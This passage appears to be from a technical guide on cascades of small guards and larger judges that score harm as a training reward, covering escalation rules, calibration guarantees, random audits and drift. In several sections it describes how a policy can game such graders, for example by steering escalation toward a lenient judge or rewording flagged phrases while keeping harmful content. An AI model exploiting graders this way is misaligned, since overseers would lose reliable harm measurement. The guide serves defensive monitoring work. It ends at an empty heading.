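*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* instead defines uncertainty as closeness to the median probe score in a batch. Its cascade sends the k% of cases closest to the median to a larger model and averages the two scores. The task was to recognize conversations with serious real-world consequences, a category related to harm but much broader. Escalating 40% of cases to a fine-tuned 8B model worked as well as using that model on every case. In general, the cascade matched the larger models with a third to a half of their compute, but it did not beat the best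 result from the strongest one, a prompted 70B model.

The median rule worked in that study because half the test examples were high-stakes, so the median was near the boundary between the two classes. In a batch with 1% harmful rollouts, the median rollout is plainly harmless. Escalating the 10% of rollouts closest to the median would send the judge about 1,000 safe answers and almost none of the difficult ones. When harm is rare, the band should be around the score at which a rollout is about as likely to be harmful as harmless, or lower if missing a harmful rollout is much worse than flagging a harmless one.

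### A weak first stage means more escalation

The escalation rate a cascade needs depends heavily on its first stage. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested several first stages that give a verdict without writing out reasoning, and escalated uncertain cases to Anthropic's Opus. The benchmarks measured how well the judges compared responses in general, not how well they detected harm.

| First stage | Benchmark | Escalated | Cascade accuracy | Opus alone |
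| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jev 1.14 | LLMBar | 10% | 90.7% | 91.7% |
| pplx-decider 1.2 | LLMBar | 17% | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| Kev-4B | LLMBar | 80% | within 1 point of Opus | 91.7% |
| Jev 1.14 | JudgeBench | 60% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| pplx-decider 1.2 | JudgeBench | 41% | 91.5% | 94.4% |
| Kev-4B | JudgeBench | 67% | 5 points below Opus | 94.4% |

The Kev-4B cascade saved the least where it was most accurate. It had to escalate four fifths of LLMBar to come close to Opus, and choosing cases by uncertainty was only 1.5 to 5 points better than choosing them at random. On LLMBar, the cascades with Jev and pplx-decider cost 15% and 21% as much as Opus. Subtracting their escalation rates leaves only 4 or 5% for the first stages, so most of the cost in both cascades came from escalation.

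Jev needed 10% escalation on one benchmark and 60% on the other, so a developer cannot assume that a published escalation rate will apply to a different task.

*GLiNER Guard* has a similar result for safety. It pairs an encoder of 147 million parameters with the 8B version of YuFeng-XGuard, and escalates whenever the encoder's confidence is below a threshold. With the threshold at 0.95, the cascade reached an F1 score of 65.0 on responses and escalated 35% of them. Raising the threshold to 0.99 increased the F1 score to 70.2 but also increased escalation to 58%. Even if the encoder used no compute, the second setting would save only 42% of the compute needed to run the 8B guard on every response. A stronger first stage might use several times as much compute as the encoder and still lower the total by escalating fewer responses.

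### Uncertainty and the value of a second opinion

An uncertain guard is more likely to be wrong, but a judge call is only useful if the judge is more likely to be right. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, prove that the best rule is to escalate rollout x when

$$P(\text{judge correct} \mid x) - P(\text{guard correct} \mid x) > c ,$$

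where c is the cost of a judge call, expressed in the same units as the cost of an error.

Suppose the guard and the judge each have a 55% chance of grading rollout A correctly, perhaps because the rulebook is ambiguous. On rollout B, the guard has an 80% chance and the judge 99%. A rule that escalates the rollouts the guard is least certain about would send A to the judge first, without making a correct grade any more likely. Escalating B would raise the chance of a correct grade by 19 percentage points.

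Ranking rollouts by the guard's uncertainty gives the right order for escalation if the judge is equally accurate on every rollout, and a nearly perfect judge comes close to this. Jitkrittum and colleagues identify three situations where uncertainty can fail badly: the second model is a specialist that works well on only some inputs, the labels are noisy, or the data differ from the training data. All three can occur when scoring harm. For example, a judge may know chemistry much better than cybersecurity, and human labellers often disagree about borderline answers.

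*SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured how much routing could improve. It paired the 1B and 8B versions of Llama Guard 3 and tested them on responses from WildGuardMix. The last column gives the share of cases that used the 8B model's verdict.

| Grader | F1 | Use of the 8B model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1B guard alone | 0.670 | 0% |
| 8B guard alone | 0.709 | 100% |
| Perfect routing | 0.815 | 5.3% |

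Perfect routing uses the 8B verdict only when the 1B guard is wrong and the 8B guard is right. It beats the 8B guard alone by more than ten points because the 8B guard also makes mistakes that the 1B guard avoids. No real router can do this, since it would need to know the correct label.

Lee and colleagues trained a small network, the router, to predict those cases from the 1B guard's internal state. Its F1 score for identifying them averaged 0.505 over six benchmarks, compared with 0.346 for a rule based on the guard's uncertainty. On the WildGuardMix responses, the cascade's safety F1 was 0.731 with the router and 0.715 with the uncertainty rule. The router therefore achieved about 40% of the possible gain over the 1B guard, and the uncertainty rule about 30%.

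Routing can do little to correct errors that both stages make. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared Jev with three inexpensive language-model judges. According to the summary in *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), the other judges repeated nearly all of Jev's most confident errors, so a cascade starting with Jev saved money but barely beat the best single judge. On seven datasets, the cascade matched the best language-model judge at 5.6% to 46.8% of its cost.

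A developer can test whether the judge shares the guard's errors by running it on the guard's most confident mistakes from a labelled test set. If the judge repeats most of them, a higher escalation rate will not help. A judge from a different model family or a clearer rulebook might help.

### Calibrate-Then-Delegate

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, combine a prediction of the judge's usefulness with a statistical guarantee. Their first stage is a safety probe. They define the *delegation value* of an input x with correct label y as

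$$v(x,y) = P_{\text{judge}}(y \mid x) - P_{\text{probe}}(y \mid x) ,$$

the probability that the judge assigns to the correct label minus the probability that the probe assigns to it. A positive value means that replacing the probe's score with the judge's would improve the grade, and a negative value means that it would make the grade worse.

Two of their examples show how escalating by uncertainty can select the wrong cases. In the first, the probe correctly treated a routine wrist scan report as low-stakes, scoring it 0.05, but the judge scored it close to 1, so the delegation value was −0.95. The uncertainty rule still escalated the report because its score was near the median of the batch. In the second, the judge correctly classified a conversation about damaging someone's car that the probe had missed, so the delegation value was close to +1. The uncertainty rule ranked this conversation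 100th of 128 and did not escalate it.

Since the correct label is unknown during grading, Pona and colleagues train a second probe to predict v from the same activations. They calculate its training targets by running both the safety probe and the judge on labelled examples. The second probe adds almost no compute per rollout. Its predictions are rough, and their rank correlation with the true v is 0.33 for a strong judge and 0.57 for a weak one.

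The next step is to choose the threshold on the predicted value above which the cascade escalates. To keep escalation within a budget, the procedure is:

1. Try 100 thresholds on one part of the calibration data and measure each one's escalation rate and accuracy. Discard any threshold if another one is at least as good on both measures and better on one.
2. On a separate part of the data, test the remaining thresholds, starting with the one that escalates least. A threshold passes if the observed escalation rate is low enough to reject, with 90% confidence, the hypothesis that the true rate exceeds the budget. Stop at the first failure.
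3. Among the thresholds that passed, choose the one with the highest accuracy on the first part of the data.

The second part has about 555 examples in the paper's setup. With an escalation budget of 30%, a threshold passes only if it escalates no more than about 27.5% of these examples. The margin of about 2.5 points allows for chance variation in the sample and shrinks as the calibration set grows. The procedure can also guarantee a minimum accuracy and then choose the threshold with the fewest judge calls.

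#### Results

The experiments used four datasets from *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, each with equal numbers of high- and low-stakes examples. The probes read the activations of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The strong judge was the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, and the weak judge was the same Llama model, which was less accurate than the safety probe.

With the strong judge and a 35% budget, Calibrate-Then-Delegate beat the median rule by 4.0 points of AUROC and 2.8 points of accuracy. AUROC is the probability that a grader ranks a random high-stakes example above a random low-stakes one. Most of the gain came from the delegation value. When Pona and colleagues used it to pick a fixed number of cases per batch, without the calibrated threshold, the gains were 3.8 points of AUROC and 2.8 points of accuracy.

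With the weak judge, Calibrate-Then-Delegate beat the median rule by 4.4 points of AUROC and 6.6 points of accuracy. It stopped escalating at about 35% of inputs, even when the budget allowed 80%, because more calls did not improve the results. The median rule always uses its whole budget. Calibrate-Then-Delegate could thus find some inputs worth escalating even though the judge was worse than the probe overall.

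Calibrate-Then-Delegate's advantage over the median rule varied with the type of conversation. On tool-use conversations, with the strong judge and a 20% budget, the median rule escalated 35.3% of cases, with an average delegation value of 0.16, while Calibrate-Then-Delegate escalated 7.5%, with an average of 0.30. On conversations about online harm, the cases the median rule escalated had a slightly higher average value (0.49 against 0.47), but it escalated only 11.4% of conversations, while Calibrate-Then-Delegate escalated 31.8%.

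Pona and colleagues also tested the accuracy guarantee on 500 random splits of the data. The target was at least 80% accuracy, with at most a 10% chance of choosing a threshold that falls short. The comparison method accepted any threshold that reached 80% on the calibration data, without a statistical test.

| | Calibrate-Then-Delegate | No statistical test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trials that violated the accuracy target | 5.6% | 43.6% |
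| Trials that produced a threshold | 66.0% | 99.2% |
| Average escalation rate | 45.2% | 20.8% |
| Average accuracy | 82.3% | 80.3% |

The guarantee held, but the average escalation rate more than doubled, and in a third of trials the procedure found no acceptable threshold. In those trials, the developer has to collect more calibration data, accept a lower target or escalate everything. The 5.6% violation rate counts those trials as successes. Among the trials that produced a threshold, about 8.5% violated the target.

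#### Applying it to a harm reward

When harm is rare, the developer should set a limit on the share of harmful rollouts that the cascade misses, and a separate limit on false alarms, rather than an accuracy target. If 1% of rollouts are harmful, a grader that labels every rollout safe is 99% accurate but misses all the harmful ones.

The same kind of test works for a miss rate, but only harmful rollouts count. To show with 90% confidence that one fixed cascade misses no more than 10% of harm, a developer needs 22 harmful rollouts with no misses, or 91 with at most five. A random sample would need about 9,100 rollouts to contain 91 harmful ones. Labelling only the rollouts that the guard flags would take less work but would leave out the guard's misses, which are the errors the test is supposed to measure.

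A fixed threshold also suits asynchronous grading, because the software can decide whether to escalate a rollout as soon as it finishes, while the median rule has to wait for the whole batch. But the judge's workload then varies from step to step. At an average escalation rate of 30%, about 614 of a step's 2,048 rollouts go to the judge, and chance alone will often move that number by 20 or more. It will vary more if all the rollouts for a difficult prompt tend to be escalated together. The judge pool therefore needs some spare capacity even when the budget guarantee holds.

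### Judges that can abstain

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) gives a similar guarantee for judges that choose the better of two responses. The verdicts its cascade gives will agree with humans at a chosen rate. The cascade starts with Mistral-7B and moves to GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4 whenever the current judge's confidence is too low. If GPT-4's confidence is also too low, the cascade abstains.

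The judges' probabilities overstated how often humans would agree with the verdicts. Jung and colleagues therefore prompted each judge several times, each time with a few example verdicts that simulate a different human annotator, and averaged the probabilities. For GPT-4, this at least halved the calibration error.

On real chatbot conversations, with 500 calibration examples and a target of 85% agreement with humans, the cascade met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits. GPT-4, judging every case alone, agreed with humans about 78% of the time. GPT-4 gave only 17.5% of the cascade's verdicts, but the cascade abstained on 37% of cases. Human annotators agreed less with one another on those cases.

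With five simulated annotators, repeated prompting made the cascade cost 2.8 times as much as one GPT-4 call per case. With one annotator, it cost 0.66 times as much, and the share of cases that received a verdict fell only from 63.2% to 60.9%. One annotator is therefore the better choice when the aim is to save compute.

During training, an abstention leaves a rollout without a grade, so a 37% abstention rate would remove many rollouts from their groups. The remaining grades would be more reliable but come mostly from easy cases. For a harm reward, abstention is more useful for sending a few difficult rollouts to human reviewers, whose labels can improve the rulebook and the next calibration set.

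### When the data change

Both guarantees assume that the calibration examples and the new inputs are independent samples from the same distribution. If the new inputs come from a different distribution, the stated probabilities no longer apply. The cascade may still work well, but the calibration test cannot show that it does.

Jung and colleagues tried one such change by calibrating on responses from one set of models and testing on responses from another. The agreement guarantee still held in more than 90% of trials, with slightly more abstentions. This is encouraging, but both sets of responses were ordinary chatbot answers.

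Larger changes can make a first stage miss most attacks. One probe that Kramár and colleagues trained on short prompts missed 10% of short attacks and 88% of long ones. If the probe had scored the missed attacks as clearly safe, a cascade that escalates flagged or uncertain prompts would not have sent them to the judge. The cascade's escalation rate could also have fallen, reducing the compute it used while it became less accurate.

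The calibration set should contain the response lengths, languages, topics and kinds of prompts that the run will use, and the developer should check the miss rate for each separately. An overall miss rate of 5% could hide a rate of 50% on a topic that makes up a tenth of the harmful examples. Even careful calibration can become outdated as training changes the policy.

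## Using the cascade's score as a training reward

When a cascade filters a deployed model's traffic, each verdict is used on its own. Training compares the scores of rollouts within a group, so a difference between the two graders can look like a difference between rollouts. The policy also adapts to the grader, and over thousands of updates it can drift towards outputs that the grader misjudges and that no fixed test set contained.

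### A cascade in a training run

*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a cascade in online reinforcement learning. The first stage is a reward model built from Llama 3.1 8B and trained on 6,766 pairs of responses with human preferences. It takes a prompt and two responses and outputs a number p, which is positive if the first response looks better and negative if the second does. The second stage is the judge, DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model.

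The reward model also outputs an uncertainty u, which is close to 1 for text like its training data and rises as the text becomes less familiar. This is different from a lack of confidence. Two equally good answers to a familiar question are probably a close call for the judge too, and because their u is low, the cascade does not escalate them. With a threshold ū, the score for rollouts i and j is

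$$\tilde p(i,j) = \begin{cases} p(i,j) & \text{if } u(i,j) \le \bar u \\ J(i,j) & \text{if } u(i,j) > \bar u \end{cases}$$

where J is 2 if the judge prefers i, −2 if it prefers j, and 0 for a tie. On the reward model's scale, a score of 2 means an 88% chance that i is better.

The leave-one-out advantage equals the average difference between a rollout's reward and the reward of each other rollout in the group. Pairwise scores are therefore enough to compute it:

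$$A_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \tilde p(i,j) .$$

Suppose the reward model prefers A to B by 0.3, to C by 0.5 and to D by 0.9. It prefers B to C by 0.2 and to D by 0.6, and it prefers C to D by 0.1. Only the pair of C and D is unfamiliar, and the judge also prefers C.

| Rollout | Advantage without the judge | Advantage with the judge's verdict on C and D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | +0.57 | +0.57 |
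| B | +0.17 | +0.17 |
| C | −0.20 | +0.43 |
| D | −0.53 | −1.17 |

C now has a higher advantage than B, although the reward model ranks B above C and the judge never compared them. A single verdict can cause this reversal because every preference from the judge counts as 2, however slight.

### Training results

The policy also started as Llama 3.1 8B. It trained on 19,456 prompts with four answers each, which gives six pairs per prompt and 116,736 pairs in total. For comparison, Xu and colleagues also sent about as many pairs to the judge but chose them at random. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0 measure how often a grader model prefers the policy's answer to one from an older GPT-4 model, and MT-Bench scores answers from 1 to 10.

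| Pairs sent to the judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy before training | 24.5% | 22.3% | 7.47 |
| None | 28.1% | 25.4% | 7.65 |
| 6.6%, by uncertainty | 28.9% | 26.3% | 7.65 |
| 9.0%, by uncertainty | 28.9% | 26.3% | 7.63 |
| 18.3%, by uncertainty | 29.8% | 26.5% | 7.71 |
| 6.4%, at random | 26.5% | 25.7% | 7.71 |
| 9.3%, at random | 27.7% | 25.1% | 7.41 |
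| 17.5%, at random | 28.5% | 26.0% | 7.45 |

On Arena-Hard, training with the reward model alone gained 3.6 points, and sending 18.3% of pairs to the judge added 1.7 more. The confidence intervals are about two points either way, so the second gain could be chance. But uncertainty routing beat random routing at every budget on both Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, which makes it more likely that the choice of pairs matters.

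When a random 6.4% of pairs went to the judge, the policy scored lower on Arena-Hard than it did with no judge. This may also be chance, but it would be expected if occasional verdicts of ±2 disrupted the rankings within groups that the reward model was already ranking well.

### Judge time and the request limit

On RewardBench, a test with 2,985 pairs of responses, scoring took 107 seconds with the reward model alone and 1,113 seconds when DeepSeek-R1 judged every pair. Most of the difference comes from the judge's API limit of 200 requests a minute. At that rate, 2,985 requests take 896 seconds, or 89% of the 1,006 seconds the judge added. On the larger RM-Bench, with 11,943 pairs, the limit accounts for about 70% of the added time. The timings are therefore a poor guide to how fast DeepSeek-R1 would be on a developer's own GPUs.

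Under the same limit, judging all 1,536 pairs in a training batch would have taken at least 7.7 minutes, and almost ten hours over the run. With 18.3% of pairs sent to the judge, a batch needed about 280 calls, or 84 seconds. Xu and colleagues suggest adjusting the threshold during a run to keep the number of calls within the limit. This is risky for a harm reward, because a batch with many unfamiliar rollouts would raise the threshold just when the judge is most useful.

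### Results on safety

Uncertainty routing was clearly better than random routing on the benchmarks overall, but the safety results are mixed. The two middle columns use the highest escalation rate Xu and colleagues tested on each benchmark, 42.5% for RewardBench and 44.1% for RM-Bench.

| Accuracy on | No judge | Uncertainty routing | Random routing | Judge on every pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
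| RewardBench, all parts | 87.3% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 92.3% |
| RewardBench, safety | 89.4% | 90.0% | 91.6% | 91.1% |
| RM-Bench, all parts | 68.0% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 88.1% |
| RM-Bench, safety | 91.2% | 92.7% | 91.6% | 92.0% |

On safety, the judge beat the reward model by only 1.7 points on one benchmark and 0.8 on the other. Most of the overall gain came from reasoning, mathematics and code. Random routing's 1.6-point lead on RewardBench's safety part probably amounts to about a dozen pairs, so it doesn't show that random routing is better. But these results give no good evidence that unfamiliarity identifies the safety errors a judge can fix. Even across all subjects, Xu and colleagues report correlations of only −0.21 and −0.23 between uncertainty and accuracy.

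The training run tested helpfulness. Safety was one of six criteria in the judge's instructions, but none of the three final benchmarks measured harm. No run used the judge on every pair, so the results also don't show how much of the benefit of full judging the cascade kept.

### Two graders in one group

Most harm graders score each rollout separately, which makes the problem of mixed scales worse. For example, the guard might score one of four equally harmless rollouts, A, at 0.30 and the other three at 0.20. The cascade escalates any rollout scoring above 0.25 to the judge, which would score all four at 0.05. The reward is again the negative of the harm score.

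| Rollout | Advantage, guard only | Advantage, cascade | Cascade, divided by the group's standard deviation | Advantage, judge on all four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | −0.10 | +0.15 | +1.73 | 0 |
| B, C and D | +0.03 | −0.05 | −0.58 | 0 |

The cascade gives A the best advantage in the group because A looked slightly suspicious. In general, if the judge's harm scores are d lower than the guard's, a lone escalated rollout gains a false advantage of d.

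With normalization, A's advantage would still be +1.73 even if the graders differed by only 0.0015. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that dividing by the spread of rewards amplifies noise most on prompts where that spread is small.

More rollouts do not remove this error, because it is systematic. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) proves that random, zero-mean reward errors leave the expected policy update unchanged and only add noise, which shrinks as the number of rollouts grows. A systematic error adds its own gradient to the expected update. Here, the average error is d times the escalation rate, so its gradient is d times the gradient of the escalation rate. The escalation rate therefore becomes part of the training objective. The policy learns to trigger escalation when the judge is mild and to avoid it when the judge is strict.

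Graders often differ in strictness. *RANGER* (2026) used three sizes of judge to reward a model for finding relevant information in a graph. The 8B judge gave the most generous scores and the 128B judge the strictest. If small guards are also more generous than large judges when scoring harm, the policy would learn to avoid escalation, which is more dangerous than learning to seek it.

### Putting the scores on one scale

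One remedy is to convert the guard's scores to the judge's scale. A simple method, Platt scaling, fits two numbers, a and b:

$$g' = \sigma\big(a \cdot \text{logit}(g) + b\big), \qquad \text{logit}(g) = \ln\frac{g}{1-g} ,$$

where σ is the inverse of the logit. In the example, a = 1 and b = −1.56 turn the guard's 0.20 into 0.05, and the false advantages disappear. The developer should fit a and b on a random sample of rollouts that both graders have scored. Escalated rollouts alone would cover only the part of the scale that the guard already finds suspicious.

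Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, used this method to train a model on mathematics. They fitted a 26-billion-parameter grader on 1,024 labelled responses from other models and then froze it. Over 25,600 responses from the policy, its probabilities were off by 0.074 on average, against 0.141 for a grader whose verdict came from the token probabilities of the same underlying model. The policy's accuracy on the MATH500 test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost the same as the 76.9% reached by training with the answer key. But on problems that the policy mostly failed, the grader's average score was 0.28, while the fraction of correct answers was only 0.17. Because a grader that is right on average can still be wrong on hard cases, a harm grader needs a separate check for each major topic.

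Another remedy is to have the judge score every rollout in a group if the guard flags any of them. A constant difference between the graders then cancels out when the software subtracts the baseline. This takes more judge calls. At a 2.9% escalation rate, a group of eight has a 21% chance of containing at least one escalated rollout if the flags are independent. Flags tend to fall on the same prompts, so the actual figure is between 2.9% and 21%. The eight calls share a prompt, so caching reduces the compute they need. But the judge may have to wait for the last rollout before scoring the first.

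Pairwise verdicts, as in the cascade by Xu and colleagues, avoid subtracting a guard's score from a judge's. But the example with C and D showed that they don't put the two graders on one scale. The number of pairs also grows quickly, from 6 in a group of 4 to 120 in a group of 16. Comparisons are a poor fit for a tail objective because they show which answer is worse but not whether either is dangerous.

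Calibration is the best default of the three because the only extra judge calls it needs during training are those that keep the fit up to date. Whole-group escalation is a good addition for prompts on high-risk topics.

### Correcting the guard with random audits

Even on a common scale, the guard alone still grades most rollouts, and its mistakes on them go straight into the reward. The training software can correct these mistakes on average by sending a random sample of rollouts to the judge. Let g be the guard's score for a rollout, J the score the judge would give, and q the probability of an audit. Z is 1 if the software audits the rollout and 0 if it does not. The corrected score is

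$$s = g + \frac{Z}{q}\,(J - g) .$$

An unaudited rollout keeps the guard's score. For an audited one, the software multiplies the gap between the graders by 1/q, so that it also stands in for similar rollouts without an audit. Z has an average of q and a variance of q(1−q), which gives

$$E[s] = g + \frac{q}{q}(J-g) = J, \qquad \text{Var}[s] = \frac{q(1-q)}{q^2}(J-g)^2 = \frac{1-q}{q}(J-g)^2 .$$

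The corrected score is therefore an *unbiased* estimate of J, meaning that its average over the random audits is J. Leave-one-out advantages only add and subtract scores, so they are unbiased too, and the expected update is the same as if the judge had graded everything. The formula works for both rewards and harm scores, since one is the negative of the other.

*Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) analyzes the same formula as a way to estimate averages when labels are expensive. The formula belongs to an older family of *doubly robust* methods, which *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015) describes as a model's estimate plus a correction wherever data exist. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (2024) applied these methods to preference training for language models. The guarantee is mathematical, but these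 papers did not test it on a harm reward.

The correction requires the software to draw Z at random after the rollout exists, and q to be above zero for every rollout, though q can vary between rollouts. An ordinary cascade has q = 1 for escalated rollouts and q = 0 for the rest, so it never corrects the guard's confident mistakes. The correction also reproduces the judge's mistakes, because it targets J rather than the true harm.

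The correction makes the score noisier. If the guard gives a harmful rollout 0.1, the judge would give it 0.9 and q is 0.1, the corrected score is 0.1 nine times out of ten and 8.1 otherwise. The average is 0.9, but the standard deviation is 2.4. Limiting scores to the range from 0 to 1 would remove the spike but also most of the correction, because the average would fall to 0.19.

A developer can reduce the noise by auditing some rollouts more than others. In the earlier batch of 10,000 rollouts, the guard flagged 90 harmful rollouts and 198 harmless ones, and missed ten harmful ones. Suppose the graders differ by 0.7 on every rollout the guard got wrong, by 0.1 on the 90 correct flags and by 0.05 on the rest. Each plan below uses about 774 judge calls.

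| Plan | Average added variance per score |
| --- | --- |
| Audit 7.7% of all rollouts | 0.15 |
| Judge every flagged rollout and audit 5% of the others | 0.055 |
| The same, after calibration removes the 0.05 gap | 0.009 |

If the judge gives harmful rollouts a score of 0.8 and harmless ones 0, the variance of its scores is 0.006. Even the best plan therefore more than doubles the variance, which is tolerable in a large batch but not in a small one.

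*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) shows that the best audit probability, q, is proportional to the typical size of the guard's error on similar inputs. Estimating that size from the guard's own uncertainty is dangerous. If the guard is confidently wrong by 0.7 and q is therefore only 0.1%, the variance for that rollout is about 490. In a test on survey data with a poorly trained model, sampling by uncertainty did worse than sampling at random. Li and colleagues therefore mix the two methods. An equal mix with a uniform 5% audit keeps q at 2.5% or more, which limits the variance in the example to 19.

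A simpler correction is available for graders that give yes-or-no labels. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) shows that, without normalization, random labelling errors multiply the expected update by one minus the false-alarm rate minus the miss rate. With 2% false alarms and 10% misses, the expected update shrinks to 88% of its error-free size but keeps its direction. This result holds only if the error rates do not depend on what the rollout says, so it does not apply to a guard that misses one style of harmful answer more often than another.

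### Cutoffs and normalization

The audit correction works only if the later steps add and subtract scores or multiply them by fixed numbers, and a tail cutoff does neither. In the example with scores of 0.1 and 8.1, a rollout that belongs in the tail gets there only one time in ten. A mild rollout with a guard score of 0.1 and a judge score of 0.2 gets a corrected score of 1.1 when audited, above an unaudited rollout that the guard scored 0.99. The tail would fill with audited rollouts that the judge scored slightly higher than the guard did.

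With a fixed cutoff t, the software can apply the cutoff before the correction. It computes h(g) and h(J), where h(x) is the amount by which x exceeds t, or zero if it does not, and then uses

$$s_t = h(g) + \frac{Z}{q}\big(h(J) - h(g)\big) .$$

This estimate is unbiased for h(J). The guarantee fails again if the software sets t from the same noisy scores, for instance to select the worst 5% of the current batch. Estimating t from earlier, fully judged rollouts avoids this, but t then reflects an older version of the policy.

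Dividing by the group's standard deviation causes a similar problem. Suppose the guard gives all four rollouts in a group a score of 0.1, while the judge would give rollout D 0.9 and the other three 0.1. The audit probability is 10%.

| | D's advantage if audited | D's advantage if not | Average | With the judge on all four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave-one-out | −8.0 | 0 | −0.80 | −0.80 |
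| Divided by standard deviation | −1.73 | 0 | −0.17 | −1.73 |

With normalization, D gets only a tenth of the intended push, because the large correction also increases the standard deviation it is divided by. Subtracting the group's mean instead of the leave-one-out baseline is harmless. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that the two differ only by the constant factor (G−1)/G, while dividing by the standard deviation changes the objective.

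Many training programs also limit the size of each update. A corrected score of 8.1 can hit such a limit, which brings back some of the bias. A developer should log how often scores hit the limit and raise q if this is common.

### Drift

The guard's error rates also change during training. Suppose 1% of the policy's rollouts are harmful and the guard misses 10% of those. Suppose training then removes 95% of the harmful rollouts the guard catches and none of those it misses.

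| Share of all rollouts | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful and caught | 0.90% | 0.045% |
| Harmful and missed | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Guard's miss rate | 10% | 69% |

The harm that the guard detects falls by a factor of 20, but actual harm falls only by a factor of seven, and the guard now misses most of the remaining harm. This happens even if the kind of answer it misses never becomes more common. Such answers probably will become more common, because a harmful answer that the guard scores 0.02 earns almost the best possible harm reward, and any gain in helpfulness from answering the question raises its total reward further.

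A rule that escalates uncertain scores never sends these answers to the judge, because the guard is confident about them. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) counted the cases that guards got wrong with more than 90% confidence. Qwen3Guard had substantially more of them than their own guard. Several guards also jumped from low scores to near certainty when one suspicious phrase appeared, such as "credit card details". A policy could lower such a guard's score by rewording the phrase while keeping the harmful content.

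A guard that is well calibrated on one model's responses may not be on another's. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guards on responses from ten models. The average gap between Llama Guard's confidence and its accuracy was 10.5 points on responses from Llama 2 and 49.4 points on responses from Solar. A guard's calibration may also fail to hold during training, because after enough updates the policy is in effect a new model.

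In research on reward models for general quality, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that training on an imperfect reward model could work better than training on the true reward for the first few passes through the data. With longer training on the imperfect model, however, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that more data from the original policy may not help, because a reward model that cannot fit every case makes compromises suited to the responses it was trained on, and those compromises are no longer the best ones when the responses change.

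A better grader delays over-optimization. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) trained policies on reward models of different quality and scored the results with a stronger reward model. Over-optimization was most visible when the training reward model agreed with the stronger one on 73.6% of pairs, and much weaker when they agreed on 95.2%. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that larger reward models, such as one with 72 billion parameters, coped better with unfamiliar responses, and that prompts unlike the reward model's training data often made training unstable or caused it to collapse. However, Agnihotri and Kapoor saw no sign that their policy was exploiting the grader in a short run of 100 steps.

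### How many rollouts to audit

Random audits of unflagged rollouts can detect drift, and the same judge calls can supply the reward correction. If a share m of the unflagged rollouts is harmful, the chance of finding none in n audits is (1−m)ⁿ. With m = 1% and n = 300, that chance is about 5%. If 300 audits find no harmful rollouts, we can therefore be 95% confident that at most about 1% of unflagged rollouts are harmful.

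| Unflagged rollouts audited | Harmful ones found | Upper limit on the harmful share, 95% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 3,000 | 3 | 0.26% |

A limit of 1% applies to the share of unflagged rollouts that are harmful, so the guard could still be missing more than half of all harmful rollouts. In the batch of 10,000, 1% of the unflagged rollouts would be 97 harmful answers, more than the 90 that the guard caught. An audit of 300 can therefore reveal a serious failure, but it cannot show that the guard catches most harm.

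A workable procedure is:

1. Before training, audit about 3,000 unflagged rollouts from the starting policy. Use them to fit the guard's calibration and to record how much harm it misses on each topic.
2. At every step, audit a random 2% of unflagged rollouts and record each one's audit probability. In a step with 2,048 rollouts, this is about 40 judge calls, or some 70 GPU-seconds with the judge from the earlier examples.
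3. Have people check every audited rollout that the judge calls harmful, and a small random sample of those it calls safe. Otherwise, the audit cannot find harm that both graders miss.
4. After every 300 audits, or about every eight steps, compare the number of misses with the starting level. Pool the results over longer periods to check individual topics and response lengths.
5. Every few dozen steps, have the judge grade the policy's answers to a fixed set of held-out prompts, and never train on those scores.

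The human labels can also correct the judge's harm rate for the held-out prompts. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that subtracts the judge's average error on a labelled sample. If the judge labels 1.5% of the answers harmful, and labels three more answers harmful than people do in a random sample of 500, the corrected rate is 0.9%.

### Signs of drift

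The clearest warning is a training reward that rises while the held-out score gets worse. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a handbook of failures in reinforcement learning, attributes this pattern to several possible faults. One is the use of different prompt templates for training and evaluation, which is quick to rule out before blaming the guard.

Other signs can appear earlier:

- The guard's flags become rarer much faster than the harm that audits find.
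- The average gap between judge and guard moves away from zero, either overall or on one topic.
- The escalation rate changes steadily while audited harm stays the same, which suggests that the policy is responding to a difference in scale between the graders.
- Audited misses begin to share a style, such as a fictional frame, heavy padding or an opening disclaimer.

Some alarms will be due to chance. If 0.1% of unflagged rollouts are harmful, a window of 300 audits has a 3.7% chance of containing two or more misses and a 0.4% chance of containing three or more. The chance that at least one of ten windows contains two or more is 31%. Two misses are therefore a reason to double the audit rate for a while, and three are a reason to pause the run and read the rollouts.

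### Recalibrating or retraining the guard

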